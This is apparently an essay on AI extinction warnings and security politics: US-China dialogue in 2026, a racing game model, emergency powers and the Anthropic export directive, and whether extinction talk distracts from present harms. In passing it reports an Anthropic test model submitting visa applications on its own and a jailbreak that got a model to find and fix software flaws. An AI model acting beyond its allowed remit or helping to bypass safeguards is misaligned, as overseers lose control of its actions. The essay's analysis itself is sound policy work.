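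The reply mainly argues that Aschenbrenner helps to cause the race he predicts. If both governments come to believe that superintelligence will decide whether their nation survives, each will hurry, even if the other had not planned to. The reply also questions whether the Americans would ever use their lead to improve safety. A security establishment that has learned to think of a technology as a race may not notice that it has won. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

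Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent creates a further problem. A nuclear-armed rival that shared this belief would have a reason to attack before superintelligence was ready. But the same fear could also help negotiators. In 1946 one side already had the weapon and the other had to trust it to disarm, whereas nobody yet has superintelligence to give up. If only an enormous state programme can build it, as Aschenbrenner believes, governments could also stop it fairly easily by not starting one.

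The reply is weaker on what to do if nobody can bring about a pause or a shared sense of danger. When a commenter asked about this, the author answered that ordinary regulation would still be better than a national race. The value of a national lead also depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could do it within months, given enough of a lead. If he is right, the lead is valuable, but if the work would take decades, a two-year lead would help little and hurrying to get it would make matters worse.

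### Washington and Beijing in 2026

For most of 2026 the American and Chinese governments have done what Sears would have expected of rivals, but they have also begun to talk. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not limit the talks to machines cleverer than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day in almost the same words.

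The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Less than a week later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

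Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted from China's state news agency in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told a summit there that the technology was "almost completely good" but needed watching, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent then announced in an interview that the two leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times covered the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

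No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding or which operations count as major. It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States wanted to strangle China but insisted on "a favorable balance of power", as The Korea Times reported in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

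So far, neither the dialogue nor the military understanding requires either country to slow its development of AI. A channel for warning of accidents is useful even between governments that care only about themselves. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. That is sensible, but it falls well short of the mutual restraint Sears had in mind. The national framing still has more influence than the framing of security for humanity, though it has not prevented the talks.

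### A rule from ten cases

Sears studied only three of his ten cases in detail: atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. The convention is the one success among them. In *Nathan Sears*, a friendly tribute, Belfield (2023) asks whether it should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Without it, Sears would have three failures and no success to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether the features they share contributed to the failures.

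The thesis also has too few cases for its number of causes. Three conditions that can each be favourable or unfavourable make eight combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The shorter comparisons help a little, but AI is an odd case to treat as finished, because Sears completed the thesis before the public warnings of 2023.

Belfield also mentions the control of missile defences, a case that Sears left out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The preamble to the treaty mentions "all mankind", but each government had a national reason to sign. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more of them, and both would pay for a race that made neither safer. The two great powers restrained themselves in the middle of the Cold War largely by reasoning about their own security.

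Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) put less weight on rival accounts of a danger. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they examined nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, or regard them as permanent. An official who does so may fully accept a warning about humanity and still take no unusual action. Sears's evidence shows that national rivalry often obstructs cooperation, but not that a national framing always defeats it.

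### Do rivals need a common enemy?

A simple model shows how a shared danger could change what rivals do. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race for superintelligence. Each values winning at 10, losing at −10 and the death of everyone at −100, where the last figure counts only its own country's loss. If both hold back, each gets 0. If at least one races, one of them builds superintelligence, which kills everyone with probability *p*. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and the loss cancel out on average.

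| Our choice | Rival's choice | Our result if *p* is 5% | Our result if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Holds back | 4.5 | −12 |
| Hold back | Races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Race | Races | −5 | −20 |

At 5%, racing is better for us whatever the rival does. At 20%, we do best to hold back if the rival also holds back, but we should still race if the rival is racing. The change comes when

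100*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/11,

which is about 9%. No government in this model cares about humanity as a whole. Each needs only to believe that the machine endangers its own people enough, so in that limited sense the machine can serve as the common enemy.

Believing in the danger is still not enough to justify holding back. If *p* is 20%, our government should hold back only if it is more than 40% confident that the rival will too. Each side therefore needs some way to check what the other is doing, which the negotiators of 1946 never got. Both sides must also take the danger seriously. If one side puts *p* at 20% and the other puts it at 5%, the less worried side will race and the other will have to follow. A president who calls the technology almost completely good presumably puts *p* low.

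The figures are invented, and the model leaves out the possibility that hurrying makes an accident more likely. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, while companies and generals may gain from a race that harms everyone else. But it suggests that people who want restraint could put more effort into persuading governments of the danger and into inspection methods, and worry less about whether officials say "humanity" or "the nation".

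### Speaking for humanity

When China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, its government used the announcement to propose a world summit on abolishing nuclear weapons. It was speaking for humanity, but also excusing its own bomb and embarrassing two stronger rivals. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on how China has taken part in global security debates, asks what such talk of humanity and civilisation has done for the country's politics at home and abroad. The same question applies to Xi's appeal for human control of AI, because China would benefit from rules that slowed the country in the lead, and to Bessent's claim that American laboratories protect the world from dangerous Chinese models.

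Sears saw the problem in his own work. In a 2020 message that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that he had played down differences in his wish to create a single humanity. He thought that a global priority required a global discussion, in which different communities might rank the threats differently. His view is close to Hobson and Corry's fear that powerful states will present their own interests as everyone's, and it is hard to reconcile with his theory, in which three governments decide.

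A state that speaks for humanity is probably also speaking for itself, but it doesn't have to set its own interests aside. Belfield takes from Sears the lesson that "existential security is national security", since no nation survives the end of humanity. Lewis-Jones similarly looks to a "common security" arrangement between the great powers, based on the late Cold War idea that rivals can be safe only together. On this view, officials may act for purely national reasons as long as they understand that their nation's safety depends on its rival's.

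Other countries can judge a state's claim to be protecting humanity by what it offers to give up. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept inspectors years before America would give up its last bomb, while Gromyko wanted America to give up its bombs first. In 1972 both governments accepted the same limit on their missile defences, and each could count the other's sites by satellite. If Washington or Beijing proposed a limit on its own largest AI systems that was as easy to check, the other would have better evidence of its intentions than its statements about humanity.

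## Has talk of extinction produced exceptional powers?

Hobson and Corry feared that talk of existential risk would give emergency powers to a few strong states. By December 2026, governments had had three and a half years since the extinction statement to take such powers, so the fear can be compared with what they did. The comparison needs a fairly strict definition of exceptional politics, because nearly every law restricts somebody and a determined critic could call any such law an emergency measure.

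Suppose a government that fears an epidemic closes every restaurant. Its action would be exceptional if it suspended a law that gives owners a hearing, acted without the legislature's required consent, kept its reasons secret from the owners, or created a new force to carry out the closures. Governments do some of these things in ordinary times too, as when defence ministries keep secrets, so any one of them alone is weak evidence. To blame talk of extinction, a critic also needs to link the government's action to that talk. For example, officials might give humanity's survival as their reason, or treat AI more harshly than other technologies with similar dangers.

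### How governments behave in other emergencies

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, asked whether these help countries cope with natural disasters. They compared death tolls under different constitutions, controlling for the severity of each disaster, and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

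The higher death toll surprised the researchers. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This explains the loss of rights well but the deaths less well, because a president who arrests his opponents during a flood causes more deaths only if he also neglects the rescue. Countries with poor rescue services may also tend to have constitutions that favour the president, in which case the constitutions need not have caused the extra deaths. Still, the study does not support the assumption that giving the executive more freedom to act saves lives.

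Before Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer warned of a "stomp reflex" in governments facing extinction, Kemp had applied the idea to the pandemic. In *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, Kemp (2021) counted 32 countries that had used soldiers or military orders to enforce pandemic rules. That is about a sixth of the world's states, common enough to plan for. But most governments did not use soldiers, and the count can't distinguish a power grab from a quarantine checkpoint that closed when the disease receded.

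Emergencies may also look less dramatic than the theory of the exception suggests. A contributor to the law blog Balkinization (2023) went back to case studies that the International Commission of Jurists prepared in the early 1980s. Each study had to record what the government did in a crisis and which legal authority it invoked. The contributor focuses on the legal structures that governments build up to respond to a crisis, and rejects the picture of a sudden event that suspends the law until normal law returns. A search for exceptional powers over AI should therefore cover new uses of old statutes as well as outright suspensions of the law.

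### The quarrel over climate emergency

The fullest debate among political theorists about using emergency powers against a slow, global danger concerns climate change. Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argue that states should not use authoritarian powers to deal with it. Mittiga (2025), replying to them in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, sets out their argument in three steps: emergency powers are dangerous, so governments should keep them for cases of extreme urgency and necessity; climate change is not such a case; and ordinary democracy can deal with it, and better than an authoritarian government could.

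Mittiga accepts the first step and says he knows of no credible scholar who doesn't. He thinks an emergency power is legitimate only if no other option would work at the speed or scale required, if it has a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and if officials use it no more than the situation demands. He also denies advocating authoritarianism. Lazar and Wallace suggested that his position might allow forced abortions, because he wrote that policies to limit reproduction might become necessary. He answers that he meant contraception, tax incentives and better education and jobs for women, and that no environmental policy could legitimize a regime that committed horrifying violations of human rights.

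The two sides' underlying disagreement is about what counts as an emergency. Lazar and Wallace require it to be sudden and temporary as well as urgent and dangerous. On climate change they conclude, "There is time to make laws." Mittiga answers with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century. States could avert the worst by starting a huge joint effort now and keeping it up for decades. Although the danger would not be sudden or the remedy brief, he thinks this would plainly be an emergency that could justify special legal powers.

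The asteroid example shows that a distant danger can demand immediate action, but not that a government should act without its parliament, which could pass a law in a month and fund the effort for decades. Mittiga calls the requirement of brevity ad hoc, but there is a good reason for it. People can tolerate emergency powers partly because the powers lapse, and if the danger lasts for eighty years, the powers might too.

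Mittiga is more convincing on who may declare an emergency. Lazar and Wallace say an emergency begins when the proper authority declares it on legal grounds. They note that 2,364 jurisdictions in forty countries, including eighteen national governments, have formally declared a climate emergency, but they call these declarations symbolic gestures that activists partly extracted from politicians. Mittiga reasonably asks why such governments don't count as proper authorities, and who would. He also doubts that the record favours existing democracies. Annual emissions have risen by more than half since states first agreed to act in 1992, under nearly every kind of regime. He prefers disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies that are chosen by lot and have legal authority over climate policy.

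Those declarations are the most useful fact in the dispute for AI, because declaring an emergency evidently can leave ordinary politics much as it was. Thousands of public bodies used "emergency", the strongest word they had, but on Mittiga's own account almost no government then took anything close to the necessary measures.

### Laws made in the ordinary way

The most direct attempt to turn extinction warnings into law was Senate Bill 1047 in California. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down and to take reasonable care that nobody could use them for harms such as an attack causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The legislature debated and amended the bill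 for months before passing it in August 2024. OpenAI, whose head had signed the statement, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger.

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and fires. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars in damage, so it covers events far less severe than extinction.

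The European Union went further with its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission can now demand documents from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, test the models and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These are serious powers, and the Commission set up a new AI Office to help exercise them. But the European Parliament and the member states adopted the Act after three years of public argument, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The Act uses the term "systemic risk", which includes harm to public health, security and fundamental rights.

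Both Californian bills and the European Act therefore count against the idea that alarm about AI leads governments directly to emergency powers. People who feared a catastrophe went to legislatures, which gave them less than they wanted. A critic could reply that a law can be oppressive without being exceptional, and Corry's idea of riskification, in which governments regulate the conditions that make harm possible, was meant for such cases. This is a fair criticism of how far the European rules reach, but it doesn't show that governments have taken emergency powers.

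### An old emergency and a new technology

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) of AI relied on older laws. It required developers to share information with the government under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Two days after Biden signed it, the White House sent Congress *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal with the National Emergency* (2023), almost certainly the same order. President Obama had declared that emergency in 2015 over malicious cyberattacks, and Biden used it to make cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

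This is the kind of emergency the contributor to Balkinization describes. An American president extended a standing emergency to a new technology without a vote in Congress, though under statutes Congress had passed. His stated reasons, however, were mundane. In the order's opening paragraph, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, put people out of work, stifle competition and endanger national security, but he did not mention human extinction. Presidents had used the same statutes for years against other dangers, so the order shows how easily they can stretch emergency law but is little evidence of what extinction warnings do.

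### Ten days in June 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office. By the spring of 2026, AI systems had become good enough at finding flaws in software to worry his government, and officials drafted an order on these systems. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked that a few late calls had stopped an order that already disclaimed any mandatory power over the industry.

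Trump signed a version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR calls it scaled back, though Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models. His stated reasons for the order were cybersecurity and American dominance in AI.

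Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, which suggests that they didn't think they had lost much. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was more cautious, describing the order as voluntary in form but pointing to the institutions it sets up, including the NSA's classified tests and a review period before release.

Groups that rarely agree have objected to the secrecy of the review process. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation. They accepted that parts of the process might have to stay confidential, but wanted its standards, structure and requirements published. They thought the government's early access could become a power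 to keep a model from the public, and that rules known only to the largest companies would favour those companies. An intelligence agency has a good reason to hide the exact test for a cyber weapon, but a much weaker reason to hide how an affected developer could object to the result.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government did something much closer to using exceptional powers. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody rather than sort its customers by nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

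Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Schneider (2026) describes the directive in *Emergency Pod* as a private "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a notice to one company that an export restriction applies to a particular product. The department can send one without first issuing a public rule or holding a hearing. An American official confirmed that the directive existed, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

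Anthropic believed the government had acted because of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, someone had got Fable 5 to read a body of software and fix the flaws in it. If Anthropic's account is right, the measure fits Mittiga's conditions poorly. The model had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could find too, so withdrawing it would hardly have made anyone safer. Shutting off a product with hundreds of millions of users would also have been out of proportion to the discovery. But this is the account of a company whose product the government had just stopped, and officials may have known something they didn't put in the letter. Because any such reasons were secret, outsiders could not judge whether the measure was justified.

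Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. That power would resemble the European Commission's, and it is roughly what Trump had disclaimed on 2 June.

The directive comes closest to what the security critics feared, since officials acted without a hearing or a new law and kept their reasons from the company. But it gives little support to their explanation. Officials cited national security, and a hacking technique apparently prompted the directive. Governments have used export law on software for similar reasons before. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, though nobody thought it threatened human survival. Years of dire warnings may still have made officials readier to panic over a jailbreak, but a historian would need their messages from that week to show this.

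### A pledge and two task forces

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, outside auditors, and a board committee to oversee the staff who run the controls. Trump calls the accord morally binding. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it was voluntary, seems to have no legal force, and covers cyberattacks as one of its main risks.

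Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a committee of senior officials that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, though its name and chairman suggest an emergency agency. Trump said its task was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*). Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026).

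The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biological dangers, and "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules. It warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late reports of accidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and one of its leaders is to build a system for laboratories to report hacks and jailbreaks. The force therefore dealt with incidents as well as national rivalry from the start.

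The force has no known power to punish a company, but some of its members already had such powers. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. A warning from a committee he sits on may carry weight without any new statute. This makes the force harder to classify than its grand name or thin legal basis would suggest.

The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force includes the FBI, coordinates criminal and civil cases, and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges in matters involving AI. Its members can coerce people under criminal law, as they could before the task force existed. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the stated aim is to stop misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations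 and fraudsters.

Officials had heard the warnings about extinction. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, notes that many experts and people in the industry had recently warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. It adds that Trump doesn't share this fear and says nobody can hold the technology back. He still put his intelligence chief in charge of AI, so an American president can evidently take that step without accepting the extinction warning.

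### Who was left to decide

Set side by side, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Signs of exceptional politics | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | None; the governor vetoed it | Mass-casualty attacks and other critical harms |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | A new office with coercive powers, under ordinary law | Systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | None | Catastrophic risks and incidents |
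| Biden's order of 2023 | Older emergency law, with no new vote | Fraud, bias, lost jobs, national security |
| Trump's order of 2 June 2026 | Secret tests, though developers take part by choice | Cybersecurity and American leadership |
| Export directive of 12 June 2026 | No hearing or new vote, and reasons withheld | National security |
| White House accord | None; it has no legal force | Control of models, especially against cyberattacks |
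| Super Intelligence Force | A new body with no known coercive power | American leadership |
| Justice Department task force | A new body that coordinates existing powers | Misuse by foreign states and criminals |

Officials did not give human extinction as their main reason in any of these cases. The laws closest to that concern, in California and the European Union, went through legislatures in the open. The most secretive measures came from an administration concerned about hackers and rivals. This evidence supports Wæver's old worry about national security more than the newer one about humanity, because governments still justify exceptional measures in the name of the nation.

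Many decisions also stayed with the companies. Anthropic chose the trusted partners who could use its Mythos models, and added 150 organisations on the day of Trump's June order. Developers decide whether to offer a new model for government review. On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories to agree dates, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the results. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies will set the minimum standards for internal controls themselves. Company accounts are checked in a similar way, but they must also meet legal requirements.

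This result is awkward for those who warned of extinction, since many of them wanted outsiders to restrain the laboratories. In 2023 they persuaded the heads of three leading companies to sign their statement, and three years later American federal policy rests largely on those companies' promises. The result is just as awkward for critics who expected the warnings to contribute to an overbearing state. It better fits the view of critics such as O'Sullivan, who thought the companies building AI would make themselves humanity's guardians. But the warnings don't fully explain it, because Trump, who wanted America to stay ahead, ruled out federal regulation when some industry leaders were asking for it.

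Clayton has compared the task to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with the banks. Those regulators can also punish a bank that ignores the result. If his committee recommends similar powers in February and Congress grants them, companies will lose some freedom through ordinary law. If officials instead make the voluntary review compulsory without a statute, and keep the NSA's threshold secret, critics of security politics will have a much stronger case than they do now. Most of the means for doing this already exist, and Bjørnskov and Voigt's results suggest that powers which are easy to invoke do the most harm to rights.

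The public record is also incomplete, because it contains only the measures that someone disclosed. The June directive came as a private letter, and the public learned its terms because Anthropic published them the same day. A company that feared losing its government contracts might have said its model was down for maintenance.

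## Does talk of extinction push present harms aside?

Critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as when a biased program refuses somebody a loan. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial in order to disagree with it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

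The claim that talk of extinction pushes present harms aside could mean that ordinary people come to care less about those harms, that researchers and funders neglect them, or that legislators do. An experiment can show whether reading about extinction changes what people worry about. Testing the claim about researchers and funders requires a record of papers and grants over several years, and testing the one about legislators requires a record of hearings, bills and budgets. In each case the critic also has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction.

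A falling share of funding doesn't prove that work on present harms has been pushed aside. Suppose foundations spend £10 million a year on research into discrimination by algorithms, and a new donor who fears extinction adds £30 million for his cause. The share that goes to discrimination falls from 100% to 25%, but the people who study it have lost no money. If he had instead persuaded the foundations to move £5 million to his cause, the share would have fallen only to 50%, but half the work on discrimination would have stopped.

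### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines and opening texts on one topic (existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits), except for a control group, which read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

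Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines changed the average ratings as follows:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
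| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of getting a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers adjust it upwards when they run many tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 5%, three or four would have looked confirmed by chance even if all were false.

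The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harms, and in February they slightly increased it.

The result most favourable to the critics is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the threshold. People who had read about extinction thought that harms such as bias would matter less if they happened, perhaps because almost any harm looks small next to extinction. The June experiment did not repeat this result. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May. But the two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance, and the June experiment differed in using only Americans and having each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. A small effect among Britons therefore remains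 possible.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. The closest later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from AI that develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and the reported changes concern only existential risk. Still, they suggest that an evening of argument can change people's views much more than five headlines do, so the experiments may understate the effect of years of coverage. Most of the control group had presumably heard the warnings of 2023 as well.

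### What people worry about in 2026

Opinion polls show other worries about AI growing as warnings of extinction spread, whereas we would expect them to fade if extinction had crowded them out. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. Most also opposed having a data centre built in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

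People can also think extinction is likely without giving it much political attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the title thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the share among all voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups that want the public to engage with AI policy, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

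Polls can't show how worried people would have been without the warnings of extinction. Pollsters also tend to ask about dangers that most respondents can imagine happening to them. A lorry driver who fears for his job will say so, but a national sample contains few people whom a program has falsely accused of benefit fraud. Worry about jobs could rise while interest in people falsely accused fell. Even so, the claim that talk of extinction makes the public indifferent to everything else now looks weak.

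### Why a survey can't settle an agenda

People can be equally concerned about two dangers without having time to address both. For example, a parliamentary committee might have time for only one inquiry into AI. Its members first rate their concern about discrimination at 8 out of 10 and their concern about extinction at 5. After a public warning, their rating for extinction rises to 9, while their rating for discrimination stays at 8. A survey would correctly find that nobody cares less about discrimination, but the committee would now hold its inquiry into extinction.

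The warning might also have helped by making AI so prominent that parliament set up a second committee, which could have opened an inquiry into discrimination years earlier than otherwise. Whether the warning helps or hinders work on present harms depends on whether time and money are fixed, and on the choices of a few editors, donors and committee chairs. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, by contrast, came from an online panel. The researchers did ask some of them to rank the risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

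Hoes put the result more cautiously than the article's title does. In a statement from the University of Zurich (2025), she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the same experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the better conclusion, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

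### What researchers study and who pays them

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's review is the most systematic evidence about research. On 27 September 2024 they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the full articles. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

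Almost none of these articles discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. Most treated AI as an agent that develops by itself. Few considered how people might respond to it or how much power AI companies have. One exception was an article by Leggett, who compared an AI beyond human control to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

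This is a serious criticism of writing about existential risk, because anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to know who owns the machines. But it doesn't show that researchers in general neglect present harms, because Bareis and colleagues kept only articles whose main subject was existential risk and so left out work on other subjects. They acknowledge that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere", which suggests that other research is going on. Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, which is largely about the economy and the state, also appeared a few months after the search, too late to be included.

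In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) describe a rapidly growing body of research on the harms of large AI models, which also makes it hard to believe that academics have abandoned the subject. They complain that the most influential international initiatives on AI pay more attention to hypothetical dangers, and they call this a "visibility gap". If they are right, governments are overlooking research that already exists.

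The argument about money is stronger. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, says it takes long-term risks seriously. But its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that concern for the far future tends to override concern for the present. The paper accepts that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in principle help each other. It nevertheless argues that "one framework is designed to override the other", because longtermists calculate that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights.

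Loi and colleagues add that such calculations give more weight to dangers with short, simple causes. They describe another route to disaster, in which violations of rights weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by a machine with the wrong goals, and think longtermists give it far less attention because it is harder to model.

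This argument works well against a donor who decides by such sums. It doesn't apply to somebody who fears that AI will kill her within twenty years and who may also want to protect the courts. Loi and colleagues also point out that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. The amount is large, but they don't compare it with spending on present harms or show where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who had never heard of dangerous AI might have paid for malaria nets instead of audits of welfare software.

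### Bills, hearings and budgets

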